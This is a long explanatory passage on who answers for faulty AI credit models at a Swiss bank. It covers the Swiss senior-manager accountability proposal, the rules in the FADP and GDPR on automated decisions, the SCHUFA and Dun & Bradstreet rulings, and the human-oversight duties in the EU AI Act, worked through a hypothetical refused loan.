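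The bank would have to punish breaches of the duty of care by cutting variable pay or taking disciplinary measures. In 2025, the Federal Department of Finance listed written warnings and exclusion from promotion as examples of such measures. Systemically important banks, those whose failure would damage the economy, would also have to defer part of their senior staff's bonuses so that they could withhold the money if misconduct came to light. They could also reclaim bonuses already paid, but the department concedes that foreign banks have found this legally difficult, so cutting the next bonus is more reliable. The concern with pay comes from Credit Suisse, which awarded CHF 39.8 billion in performance bonuses for 2010 to 2022 while accumulating losses of CHF 33.7 billion.

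FINMA would not gain a power to fine individuals. The Federal Department of Finance said that proceedings would be too complex, because people have stronger constitutional protections than companies, and that banks could raise salaries to compensate for the risk. FINMA could instead fine the institution up to 10% of its average annual operating income over three years. It would normally publish its final decisions, naming the firm but not individuals. The head of lending might therefore lose her post and her bonus without being named in the published decision.

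The draft would also extend to all employees the duty to give FINMA information. The person who knows why a model failed may well be a data scientist several levels below anyone on the overview. To protect employees, the draft would bar criminal authorities from using self-incriminating statements that FINMA had obtained from an employee under threat of criminal penalty.

### The EU counterpart

EU law already requires similar documents from banks. Directive (EU) 2024/1619, which revised the Capital Requirements Directive, requires a statement of roles and duties for each member of the management body, each senior manager and each holder of a key function. Banks must also keep a mapping of duties that shows reporting lines and lines of responsibility. Member states had to apply these rules from 11 January 2026.

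A directive generally binds a bank only through national law, and several governments were late in passing theirs. Germany's law dates from 25 March (*Bankenrichtlinienumsetzungs- und Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Austria still had only a ministerial draft in May (Bundesministerium für Finanzen, *Nationale Umsetzung der Richtlinien (EU) 2024/1619 und (EU) 2024/2994*, 2026). In August, the EFD said implementation across the EU was still largely pending. The Zurich bank does not need an EU duty map, but a banking subsidiary in Frankfurt would have to follow the German rules.

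The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on ICT risk, has applied directly to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 5 makes the management body ultimately responsible for managing ICT risk. The management body must approve and oversee the firm's arrangements for that risk, and set clear roles for everyone with ICT duties. Its members must also keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training. The management body of a Frankfurt subsidiary would still have to answer for ICT risk after appointing a head of technology.

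DORA covers some AI failures better than others. Software that corrupts income data while reading a payslip fits easily within ICT risk. A model that runs as designed but underrates a whole group of applicants fits less well, because the technology has not failed. The bank would more naturally treat that as a credit or model risk. If it treats all its AI risks as ICT risks under DORA, it may have nobody checking for statistical errors.

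### Who would answer for the credit model?

Neither the Swiss draft nor EU law settles whether the head of lending, risk or technology answers for a faulty model. It depends on what went wrong and on what the bank has written down. For the Konstanz refusal, a responsibility map might produce the following answers:

| Failure | Likely answer | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The bank relied on the model for foreign applicants, whom it did not suit | Head of lending | Risk control cleared the model |
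| Nobody tested monthly against annual salaries | Head of risk control | Lending never mentioned that payslips differ |
| The payslip reader passed on the wrong income | Head of ICT | The software met its specification |
| The officer's screen showed only a score | Head of operations | Lending designed the procedure |
| Nobody reacted when refusals rose | Head of lending or of risk control | The other was monitoring them |

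The head of lending is the best default choice to answer to the supervisor, because she decides to lend on the model's recommendation, her unit earns the income, and she can go back to manual decisions if the model fails. The head of risk control should answer for whether the checks were adequate, and the head of ICT for whether the system did what the bank had specified. The bank cannot make one person answer for the whole model, because EFD does not allow overlapping business and control functions to be combined, so whoever profits from the loans may not also check them independently.

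Because the salary error arose in a handover, the heads of lending, ICT and risk control can each claim to have done the tasks on their signed declarations. None of their departments was responsible for the missing check, so an organisation chart would not reveal the gap. This is a weakness in the Swiss proposal, since the EFD expects banks to start their overview from the existing chart.

The responsibilities in the last row overlap. Lending and risk control both watch refusals, lending because they mean lost business and risk control because they may indicate a faulty model. If refusals of people with foreign payslips double, each may assume that the other is investigating. Naming two people for the same task can be worse than naming one, unless the map also records who has to act first.

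Banks could find both problems by tracing a few hypothetical failures through the map. For each important model, the map should at least show who approved it, who investigates unusual results and who can stop it. Under the draft, the bank must ensure that responsibilities are clear, so a gap would be the bank's failing. FINMA could intervene before the gap had harmed anyone.

If private lending contributed less than 10% of gross income, its head might not be an approved person, and responsibility would pass to a member of the executive board. If a vendor ran an essential part of the process, an approved person at the bank would have to oversee the vendor. The model's "named owner", perhaps a product manager, would probably not appear on the map, so the bank would need to record how that person reports to someone who does.

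A perfect map of responsibilities would only show FINMA whom to question. A model can fail even when the responsible manager took proper care, so FINMA would still have to examine what she knew, what she did about it, and whether a careful manager would have done more.

### Does personal accountability make banks defensive?

The main objection is that people who fear personal blame will protect themselves first. *Personal Responsibility in Swiss Banking*, a blog post from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), predicts that executives may document more, escalate more and involve more colleagues, which can improve governance but also slow the bank down. In the worst case, banks would shield individuals with elaborate documents that don't reflect how anyone really makes decisions. The post also expects particular difficulty at banks with a few hundred employees, which are just above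 the proposed threshold and often rely on informal coordination.

A head of lending who answers personally for an AI credit model might defensively insist that an officer confirm every refusal, mainly so that another name appears on the file. That would add delay and cost, and might not improve any decisions.

Both sides cite the United Kingdom, which introduced its regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to other financial firms. British senior managers need the regulators' approval, have a written statement of responsibilities, and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas. According to ZHAW, some banks discovered gaps and overlaps in their structures when they had to write down who was responsible for what. But British firms have complained of a heavy administrative burden, a regime that covers too many roles, and slow approvals.

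Britain is keeping the regime but reducing its requirements. The Treasury and the two financial regulators consulted on reform in 2025, and EFD reports that the replies supported both the regime and a lighter version of it. In April 2026, the regulators extended deadlines and simplified certification and reporting, with changes to the legislation to follow. If most of the replies came from regulated firms, as seems likely, their support is good evidence that they find the regime tolerable, but weaker evidence that it prevents misconduct.

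In Switzerland, EFD responds to the objection by saying that the regime's main purpose is prevention, not punishment, and it has already exempted most banks. EFD's *Liste der Massahmen in der Vernehmlassung zur Änderung des Bankengesetzes* estimates that setting up the regime would cost a systemically important bank between CHF 1.1 million and CHF 8 million, followed by CHF 1 million to CHF 3 million a year. This is modest for a bank of that size, though the estimate can hardly capture the cost of slower decisions.

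Industry groups remain unconvinced about the wider package. In a press release, the Swiss Bankers Association (SBVg, 2026) supports targeted reforms but argues that one bank's crisis does not justify tightening the rules for all other banks. The business federation economiesuisse, in *Die Finanzstabilität mit verhältnismässiger Regulierung stärken* (2026), likewise opposes extending the measures that followed the Credit Suisse crisis to other banks, insurers and audit firms.

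The objection is a better reason to keep the map short and accurate than to go without one. FINMA already looks for defined responsibilities for AI, so a bank has to do much of this work anyway. The more serious risk is that a manager's authority doesn't match her responsibility. ZHAW points out that many Swiss banking leaders are new in their posts. Of 100 influential bankers in a recent study, 36 had taken up their current role in 2024 or later. A new head of lending may inherit a model that her predecessor bought and a group technology team abroad maintains. Before she signs for it, she should make sure she can have it tested, corrected and switched off.

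## When must a person review an automated decision about a customer?

Under Swiss law, a bank may let a machine refuse a loan, and a person has to review the refusal only if the customer asks. EU law prohibits such automated decisions, with exceptions. Both sets of rules cover only decisions that a machine makes alone. They therefore apply to a refusal that a credit officer confirms with a click only if the officer doesn't count as a human decision-maker.

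### Article 21 of the Swiss act, step by step

Under Article 21 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Data Protection* (2020), an automated individual decision is one that is based exclusively on automated processing and has a legal consequence for the person or a considerable adverse effect on them. Refusing a loan doesn't change the applicant's legal position, so the argument will usually be about how badly the refusal affects her, and the act sets no threshold for that. A refused mortgage surely qualifies, but a refused CHF 500 increase in a card limit may not. The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC), who supervises compliance with the act, lists credit ratings in *Duty to provide information* among the areas where firms may automate individual decisions.

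If a decision meets this test, the duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever determines the purpose and means of the processing. For the Konstanz loan, the controller is the bank, even if a vendor runs the model on its behalf.

The bank must inform the applicant about the automated decision. Article 21 sets no form or deadline for this, and a plain sentence in the refusal letter should be enough. If she asks, the bank must let her state her point of view. She may also ask for a human to review the decision.

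The act sets no deadline for this review, no qualifications for the reviewer and no duty to give reasons for the outcome, and the applicant has no right to a different result. But a reviewer who merely runs the model again on the same misread salary has not reviewed the decision.

Two exceptions remove both the duty to inform and the right to a review:

- The decision is directly connected with a contract, and the bank grants the customer's request. The FDPIC gives the example of a contract on the terms the customer wanted. On that reading, an applicant who asked for CHF 30,000 and received an automated offer of CHF 20,000 keeps her rights.
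- The customer has explicitly consented to the decision being automated. Under Article 6, consent counts only if she gives it voluntarily, for one or more specific instances and on the basis of appropriate information. A line about "automated processes" deep in the general terms is unlikely to be enough.

If the applicant validly consented, the Zurich bank could rely on the consent exception to refuse the loan automatically, without having to offer a human review.

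A firm that performs public tasks for the Confederation counts as a federal body, and must label its automated individual decisions as automated.

### How the customer can find out what happened

Article 25 lets anyone ask a firm whether it processes data about them. The firm must provide the data, the purpose of the processing and any available information about the data's source. The FDPIC's *Right to information* confirms that, where relevant, the firm must also disclose that it made an automated individual decision and explain the logic behind it. The firm normally has 30 days to respond and usually may not charge. Nobody can waive this right in advance. The exceptions in Article 21 do not apply to Article 25, so an applicant who consented to automation can still ask about the logic.

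The data may be more useful to the Konstanz applicant than the logic. Suppose she earns EUR 4,500 a month and the bank's answer shows that amount as her annual income. She can spot the mistake without knowing anything about credit models, and Article 32 lets her demand a correction. She has these rights even if a human made the decision.

Article 26 allows a firm to refuse, restrict or delay the information to protect the overriding interests of third parties, or its own overriding interests if it does not intend to pass the data to third parties. A bank that wants to keep its scoring method secret will probably rely on one of these grounds, but it must tell the applicant why it is withholding information. The FDPIC can order the bank to answer.

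### What the bank must do before launch

The FDPIC stated on 9 November 2023 that the FADP applies directly to AI, and updated the statement on 8 May 2025, according to Mondaq's *FDPIC confirms direct applicability of data protection law to AI*. The FDPIC reasons that lawmakers wrote the act to cover any technology. The updated text, *Current data protection legislation is directly applicable to AI*, tells manufacturers, providers and users of AI to disclose the purpose, functionality and data sources of the processing, and links this transparency to the right to a human review.

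This goes somewhat beyond the act's list of required disclosures. When firms collect data, Article 19 requires them to disclose at least their identity, the purpose and any recipients, but it does not mention how a system works. However, the FDPIC can rely on the same article's more general duty to provide whatever information transparent processing requires. The statement is not law, but it is a good guide to how an investigation would go, because the FDPIC opens investigations and issues binding rulings.

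The FDPIC also accepts that firms may use high-risk AI if they take appropriate measures to protect people. Article 22 of the FADP therefore requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to someone's personality or fundamental rights. The bank must describe the planned processing, evaluate the risks and set out its protective measures. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the bank must consult the FDPIC, who has two months to object, or three in complex cases. The bank may skip consulting the FDPIC if it has consulted its own qualifying data protection officer.

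Article 22 gives large-scale processing of sensitive data and systematic monitoring of public areas as its two examples of high risk. Automated lending is not among them, but other processing can also be high-risk, depending on its nature, extent and purpose. A bank would find it hard to call a model low-risk if it scores every private applicant and refuses some of them without human oversight. The exemption for processing that began before September 2023 won't help the bank, because it ends once the bank collects new data, which happens with every loan application.

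Under Article 31, a firm may have an overriding interest in checking someone's creditworthiness, but only if it uses no sensitive data, no data older than ten years and no "high-risk profiling". High-risk profiling means linking data in a way that permits an assessment of essential aspects of someone's personality. A model that reads payslips probably doesn't do this. One that also reads years of card payments might, and the bank would then need another justification, such as consent.

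### Which failures are offences

The FADP's criminal provisions punish concealment more readily than the lack of a human reviewer. The maximum fine is CHF 250,000, and all the offences below require wilful conduct.

| Conduct | Is it an offence? |
|---|---|
| Not telling a customer about an automated individual decision | Yes, Article 60 |
| Giving her false or incomplete information about the decision or its logic | Yes, Article 60 |
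| Ignoring her request for information altogether | Not on the wording of Article 60 |
| Refusing to hear her view or to have a person review the decision | Not in itself |
| Launching without a required impact assessment | Not in itself |
| Lying to the FDPIC or refusing to cooperate in an investigation | Yes, Article 60 |
| Handing data to a vendor without meeting the act's conditions | Yes, Article 61 |
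| Disclosing a customer's secret data, for instance to a public chatbot | Possibly, Article 62 |
| Disobeying an FDPIC ruling that refers to the penalty | Yes, Article 63 |

So a bank employee commits no offence by refusing a human review. The applicant can report the matter to the FDPIC, who may order the bank to modify, suspend or stop the processing. Article 63 applies if the order refers to the penalty and someone at the bank wilfully ignores the order. This is a slow way to get a human review, but the risk that the FDPIC could suspend the whole lending model should prompt the bank to act sooner.

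Swiss criminal law also treats conduct as wilful if someone considers the result possible and accepts it. A product manager therefore risks a fine if the compliance team warns her that the refusal letter doesn't mention automation and she leaves it unchanged because a redesign is due next year. She would not risk one if she had simply overlooked the omission.

The fine falls on an individual, not on the bank. Under the Federal Act on Administrative Criminal Law, to which Article 64 refers, prosecutors look for the employee who committed the offence and can also pursue a superior who unlawfully failed to prevent it. They may fine the business instead only if the fine under consideration is no more than CHF 50,000 and identifying the offender would take disproportionate effort. An employee can therefore face a fine five times the maximum the bank would pay in her place. A clear record of responsibilities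 also makes the bank being fined instead less likely, because prosecutors would know whom to ask.

Cantonal authorities have five years to prosecute these offences, but they act on most of them only if someone files a complaint. The FDPIC may also file one. Customers are unlikely to complain if they never learn that their refusal was automated.

### The European rule starts from a prohibition

The equivalent EU provision is Article 22 of the GDPR, which matters to the Zurich bank only if the bank falls under the GDPR. The article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

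There are three exceptions. A firm may automate a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

| | FADP, Article 21 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Allowed, with a duty to inform | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Automated refusal | Human review on request | Needs an exception; human intervention on request |
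| Automated approval on the terms requested | No duty to inform or review | Still needs an exception |
| Explicit consent | Removes the right to review | Allows the decision, but the right to human intervention remains |
| Usual target of fines | An individual | The firm |

GDPR fines for breaching these rights can reach EUR 20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

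A lender will usually prefer the contract exception to asking for consent, but the exception applies only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract. In the Konstanz applicant's case that is open to question, because the bank employs people who can read a payslip. Automation is faster and cheaper, and a lender with thousands of online applications a day has a stronger argument for necessity than one with forty.

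In November 2025, the European Commission tried to settle this point by proposing to recast Article 22 as a list of permitted cases and to allow the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. The proposal, which belongs to a different package from the Digital Omnibus on AI, has not become law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. On 17 November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page still described the GDPR changes as planned.

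The old wording of Article 22 still applies, and the change to it may not survive. The digital rights association EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped the change. White's summary of the October position doesn't mention Article 22, so a firm would need to read the position itself to find out where the member states now stand.

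### When the score is already the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

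For Article 22 to apply, there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effects must be legal or similarly significant. The CJEU held that the score met all three conditions:

- "Decision" is a broad term and can include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
- SCHUFA produced the score by profiling, which is automated processing.
- The score affected OQ significantly because lenders drew strongly on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

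The score was therefore itself a decision, before any bank employee saw it. The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as covering cases in which bank staff took part but almost always followed the score. This is a fair account of the result, although the judges relied on the pattern of refusals and did not examine how the bank's staff handled the files.

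The Zurich bank's situation would closely match the ruling if it bought scores from a credit agency. If it built the model itself, there is no information gap, because the bank can explain its own model, and its lawyer could argue that SCHUFA is limited to arrangements with three parties. I would not expect this argument to succeed if the bank's officer nearly always confirms the score. The score determines the outcome just as surely, and having an officer confirm it would be an easy way around the prohibition. The Hamburg data protection authority evidently saw wider consequences too. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reported that, on the day of the judgment, the authority published an opinion on what the ruling meant for AI applications.

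#### Does Swiss law follow SCHUFA?

Article 21 of the FADP does not settle this. CJEU rulings do not bind Swiss courts, though the two provisions are similar enough that a Swiss judge would probably want to read the judgment.

One good reason to follow it is that the same gap exists in Switzerland, where a person can demand the logic behind a decision only if it was an automated individual decision. A credit agency could say that the bank made the decision, and the bank could say that it doesn't know how the score was calculated. Another reason is that the FDPIC's list of areas for automated decisions includes credit ratings as well as refused loans, although a short explanatory page is weak support for such a contentious point.

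However, the CJEU was worried about firms evading a prohibition, and Swiss law has no such prohibition. In Switzerland, it is also an offence to wilfully fail to inform someone of an automated decision, and courts are reluctant to interpret criminal provisions broadly. If a score counted as a decision, staff at a credit agency could be fined for not notifying people who scored badly.

A Swiss court could avoid the question in the Konstanz case by treating the refusal as the decision and finding that it rested "exclusively" on automated processing because the officer added nothing. Until a court decides, the bank can protect itself with little effort by mentioning automation in its refusal letters and offering a review.

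### What an explanation must contain

In a later CJEU case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing EUR 10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, and the agency cited trade secrecy. According to the judgment, the information the agency did give her suggested that her credit standing was very good, contrary to the assessment, and the agency stated that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

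The CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that standard, and an agency could not excuse itself by saying that its model was too complicated. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court had instead thought that CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the result.

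The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The Zurich bank could write to the Konstanz applicant that the model had used an annual income of EUR 4,500 and would have recommended approval at EUR 54,000. She would learn much more from this than from the formula, because she would see at once that the income figure was wrong.

If a firm believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests. A national rule that generally puts trade secrets first, as Austria's did, is not permissible. Swiss law is more favourable to the firm because the bank makes the first assessment and the applicant has to challenge it. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will add a separate right to an explanation for certain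 high-risk systems.

German authorities have fined financial firms for failing to explain automated credit card refusals adequately. In September 2025, the Hamburg authority announced a fine of EUR 492,000 against a firm that had automatically refused cards to several customers with good credit. When the customers asked why, the firm did not give them enough information, according to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The authority reduced the fine considerably because the firm cooperated and improved its process, and the firm accepted it. Berlin's authority had earlier fined a bank EUR 300,000 for refusing to explain an automated credit card rejection, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*.

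Both fines were for inadequate explanations, not for using automation or lacking a human reviewer. This makes sense because an investigator can prove an inadequate explanation from the letter sent to the customer, whereas showing that an officer did not really think about a file takes logs, interviews and time.

### What counts as real human involvement

Neither Swiss nor EU law defines how much a person must do before a decision stops being automated. The nearest thing to an official standard is a set of guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, token involvement is not enough. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The CJEU relied on the guidelines in its Dun & Bradstreet ruling, though on a different point.

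From this and the SCHUFA ruling, a firm can derive five practical questions. They are a working test, not a statutory one:

- Authority: can the reviewer reject the machine's recommendation without needing special permission?
- Competence: does the reviewer understand both lending and the model's known weaknesses?
- Information: can the reviewer see the underlying file and the main reasons for the score?
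- Time: does the workload allow the reviewer to read it?
- Departures: do reviewers sometimes decide against the machine?

The question about departures comes closest to the facts of SCHUFA, where the outcome matched the score in almost all cases. It is also the easiest for a bank to manipulate, since a manager could ask each officer to overturn a few recommendations a month. Recording the reasons for each departure would make this harder. A review with few departures may still be genuine, because the model may be good, but the bank then needs stronger evidence on the other four points.

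Here is how the test works for three versions of the Konstanz refusal:

| | No human | One-click confirmation | Full reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | None | Exists on paper | Officer can approve the loan |
| Competence | None | Knows lending, not the model | Knows both |
| Information | None | Score only | Payslip, input data and main reasons |
| Time | None | A few seconds | Enough to read the file |
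| Departures | None | Almost never | Happen, with recorded reasons |
| FADP, Article 21 | Applies | Probably applies, but unsettled | Does not apply |
| GDPR, Article 22, if the GDPR covers the bank | Applies | Almost certainly applies | Does not normally apply |

If no human takes part in the decision, the bank must tell the applicant that it was automated and let her request a review by a person. Under the GDPR, the bank would also need an exception to the prohibition on such decisions.

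The one-click version is the most dangerous for the bank, because its managers may sincerely believe that a person decides, even though the officer who clicks the button cannot see the income figure. If the bank treats the refusal as a human decision, it probably won't notify the customer or offer a review. It may then breach Article 21 thousands of times before anyone questions the arrangement. Its staff may have a defence to a fine if they honestly thought the officer's role was sufficient, but that defence is less convincing once somebody has warned them.

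In the full reassessment, the officer opens the payslip, sees that EUR 4,500 is a monthly figure and approves the loan. Even if she misses the error, the decision is hers, and the law does not require her to be right. Because a person made the decision, the applicant would have no right under Article 21 to have a second person review it, although she could still obtain her data under Article 25 and have the income figure corrected. If the bank had bought the score from an outside agency and usually followed it, the agency might have its own duties under SCHUFA.

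A bank can reduce its duties under Swiss law by automating only approvals and having an officer fully reassess every likely refusal. Customers have no right to a notice or review when their request is granted, and an officer will have decided every refusal. Under the GDPR, the bank would still need an exception for the automated approvals, but the contract exception is easier to defend when customers get the loan they asked for.

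## What does the EU AI Act require of the people who oversee high-risk systems?

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, so they still apply when a person genuinely makes the decision, whereas Swiss and EU rules on automated decisions do not. A credit model is covered whether it refuses loans on its own or only advises an officer who reads every payslip. If the Act covers the Zurich bank, then from December 2027 the provider of its model must build it so that people can oversee it, and the bank must appoint people who are able to do so.

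### Which systems in finance and employment are high-risk?

Annex III lists uses, not technologies. An old statistical scorecard can qualify if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, an unofficial online copy, contains the full list. These are the entries that matter most to a bank or insurer:

| Area | High-risk | Outside this entry |
|---|---|---|
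| Credit | Evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals or setting their credit score | Detecting financial fraud; scoring companies |
| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance | Motor and household insurance |
| Recruitment | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates | Scheduling interviews |
| Staff management | Decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal; allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits; monitoring and evaluating performance | Allocating shifts by availability alone |

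The fraud exception covers a tool that only flags forged payslips, but if the bank feeds those flags into the credit score, the scoring model is still high-risk.

Insurers have no such exception. The law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a life or health pricing system remains high-risk even if it can also help detect fraud. The fraud function is not high-risk only if it is properly a separate system with its own purpose. Systems used solely for claims management or product design fall outside the insurance entry.

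A bank could fall under the staff entry without expecting to. Suppose the Zurich bank wants to check whether its credit officers think about their files, and buys an AI tool that rates each officer on speed and on how often they depart from the model. That tool would also be a high-risk system, because it monitors and evaluates staff.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, give examples of systems inside and outside the list. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by 6 December. Even the final version will not be binding. In the part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk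 AI* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. At least one of four conditions must hold:

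- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured documents into structured data.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for a listed assessment, such as translating or indexing an applicant's documents.

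The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles individuals. AKOS's *High risk AI systems*, a question-and-answer page from the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms that such a system is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling: automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or performance at work.

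In SCHUFA, the CJEU treated credit scoring as profiling, so the bank cannot argue that its credit model merely "prepares" the officer's decision, however carefully the officer works. The same goes for a recruitment tool that ranks candidates. The argument is much stronger for software that only converts CVs into a common format.

The payslip reader in the Konstanz case is harder to classify. If it is a separate product that copies figures from a scanned document into a form, it doesn't evaluate anyone and probably qualifies for the exemption. But it may also be where a monthly salary became an annual one, in which case the error began in a system without high-risk duties and passed into one that has them. If a vendor sells the reader and the model as a single system, the whole system is high-risk.

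The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but according to Cooley the Parliament and Council kept it in simplified form. Vendors have a commercial reason to describe their tools as preparatory, so a bank should ask for the documented assessment before it relies on such a tool.

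### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do. The right-hand column shows how well the credit officer in the Konstanz case could do each one.

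| What overseers must be able to do | The credit officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Does not know that the model can misread income, and sees one file at a time |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | May remember a warning from a training course |
| Interpret the output correctly | Sees a score without the income behind it |
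| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can click "approve", but has no information that would justify doing so |
| Intervene in the system or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Has no means of doing so |

The officer has only one of the five abilities, and only on paper. A single person need not have all five, since Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural and requires the abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The bank could let officers override individual recommendations and give the risk team the power to stop the model when refusals rise unexpectedly. Stopping a credit model safely would mean going back to manual decisions, which requires enough staff who still know how to make them.

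The last ability is more demanding when the system is an AI agent. If the agent has refused forty applicants and is halfway through writing to them, switching it off leaves some with a letter and others without one. The provider would need to define in advance what counts as a safe state.

The duty concerning automation bias is weaker than the others. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but Article 14 does not expressly require providers to reduce it, so a provider could argue that a line of warning text is enough. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that focusing on providers does not adequately address the design and working context that cause the bias. They ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself, and they propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

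Their criticism fits the Konstanz case well. A warning to be careful would not have given the officer any information to check. A screen showing the payslip beside the income the model used would have been far more useful. A provider could still treat such a screen as part of what Article 14 requires, because officers also need it to interpret the score.

#### The accountability framework

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a documented quality management system. It must cover subjects such as design control, testing, data management, record-keeping and communication with authorities. It must also include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for all these subjects.

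The accountability framework required by Article 17 is the closest the Act comes to a responsibility map, and it applies only to providers. If the Zurich bank buys its credit model, only the vendor needs the framework. The framework need not name individuals, so a document that assigns testing to "the head of model development" should be enough. A provider may scale its quality management to its size, but it must still be rigorous enough to make the system comply.

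### Two things the Act does not require

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and override it "in any particular situation", but it does not require them to approve each output before it takes effect. A fully automated lending process could satisfy Article 14 if competent staff monitored the results, understood the model's limits and could reverse its decisions. The GDPR might still prohibit that process.

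The Act requires two people to check a high-risk system's output only for remote biometric identification, which typically means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

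Annex III excludes systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, so the two-person rule doesn't apply to a banking app that compares a customer's selfie with her passport photo. If the Zurich bank requires two signatures on a large loan, it does so under its own lending policy or banking law.

### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, deployers must assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. A deployer can therefore assign oversight to individual members of a committee, but not to the committee itself. The Act does not require the deployer to publish or register the overseers' names.

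The Act does not define any of the four conditions. "Support" is the least familiar and possibly the most useful. It plausibly includes enough time per file, access to someone who knows the model, and a manager who accepts that overrides slow the work. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has the authority to override the system but little support for doing so.

The deployer may organise its own staff and resources as it likes, provided that it implements the oversight measures the provider has indicated. For example, if the provider's instructions for use require someone to compare the model's income figure with the payslip, the bank must carry out that check but can choose who does it.

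The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out further duties that affect a bank:

- Use the system according to its instructions.
- Ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that the bank controls it. A monthly figure in a field for annual income would be hard to defend as relevant.
- Monitor the system. If using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the bank must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents immediately.
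- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.
- Tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

The last duty covers cases that data protection law leaves out. When an officer fully reassesses the Konstanz application, the decision is not automated, so neither Article 21 of the FADP nor Article 22 of the GDPR requires the bank to notify the applicant. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the bank will still have to tell her that it uses a high-risk system, because the model helped make the decision.

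The Act requires firms to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. For a loan system, six months may be too short, because an applicant might complain after a year and a pattern of wrong refusals might take longer to emerge. A suitable period could reasonably be several years, if data protection law permits it.

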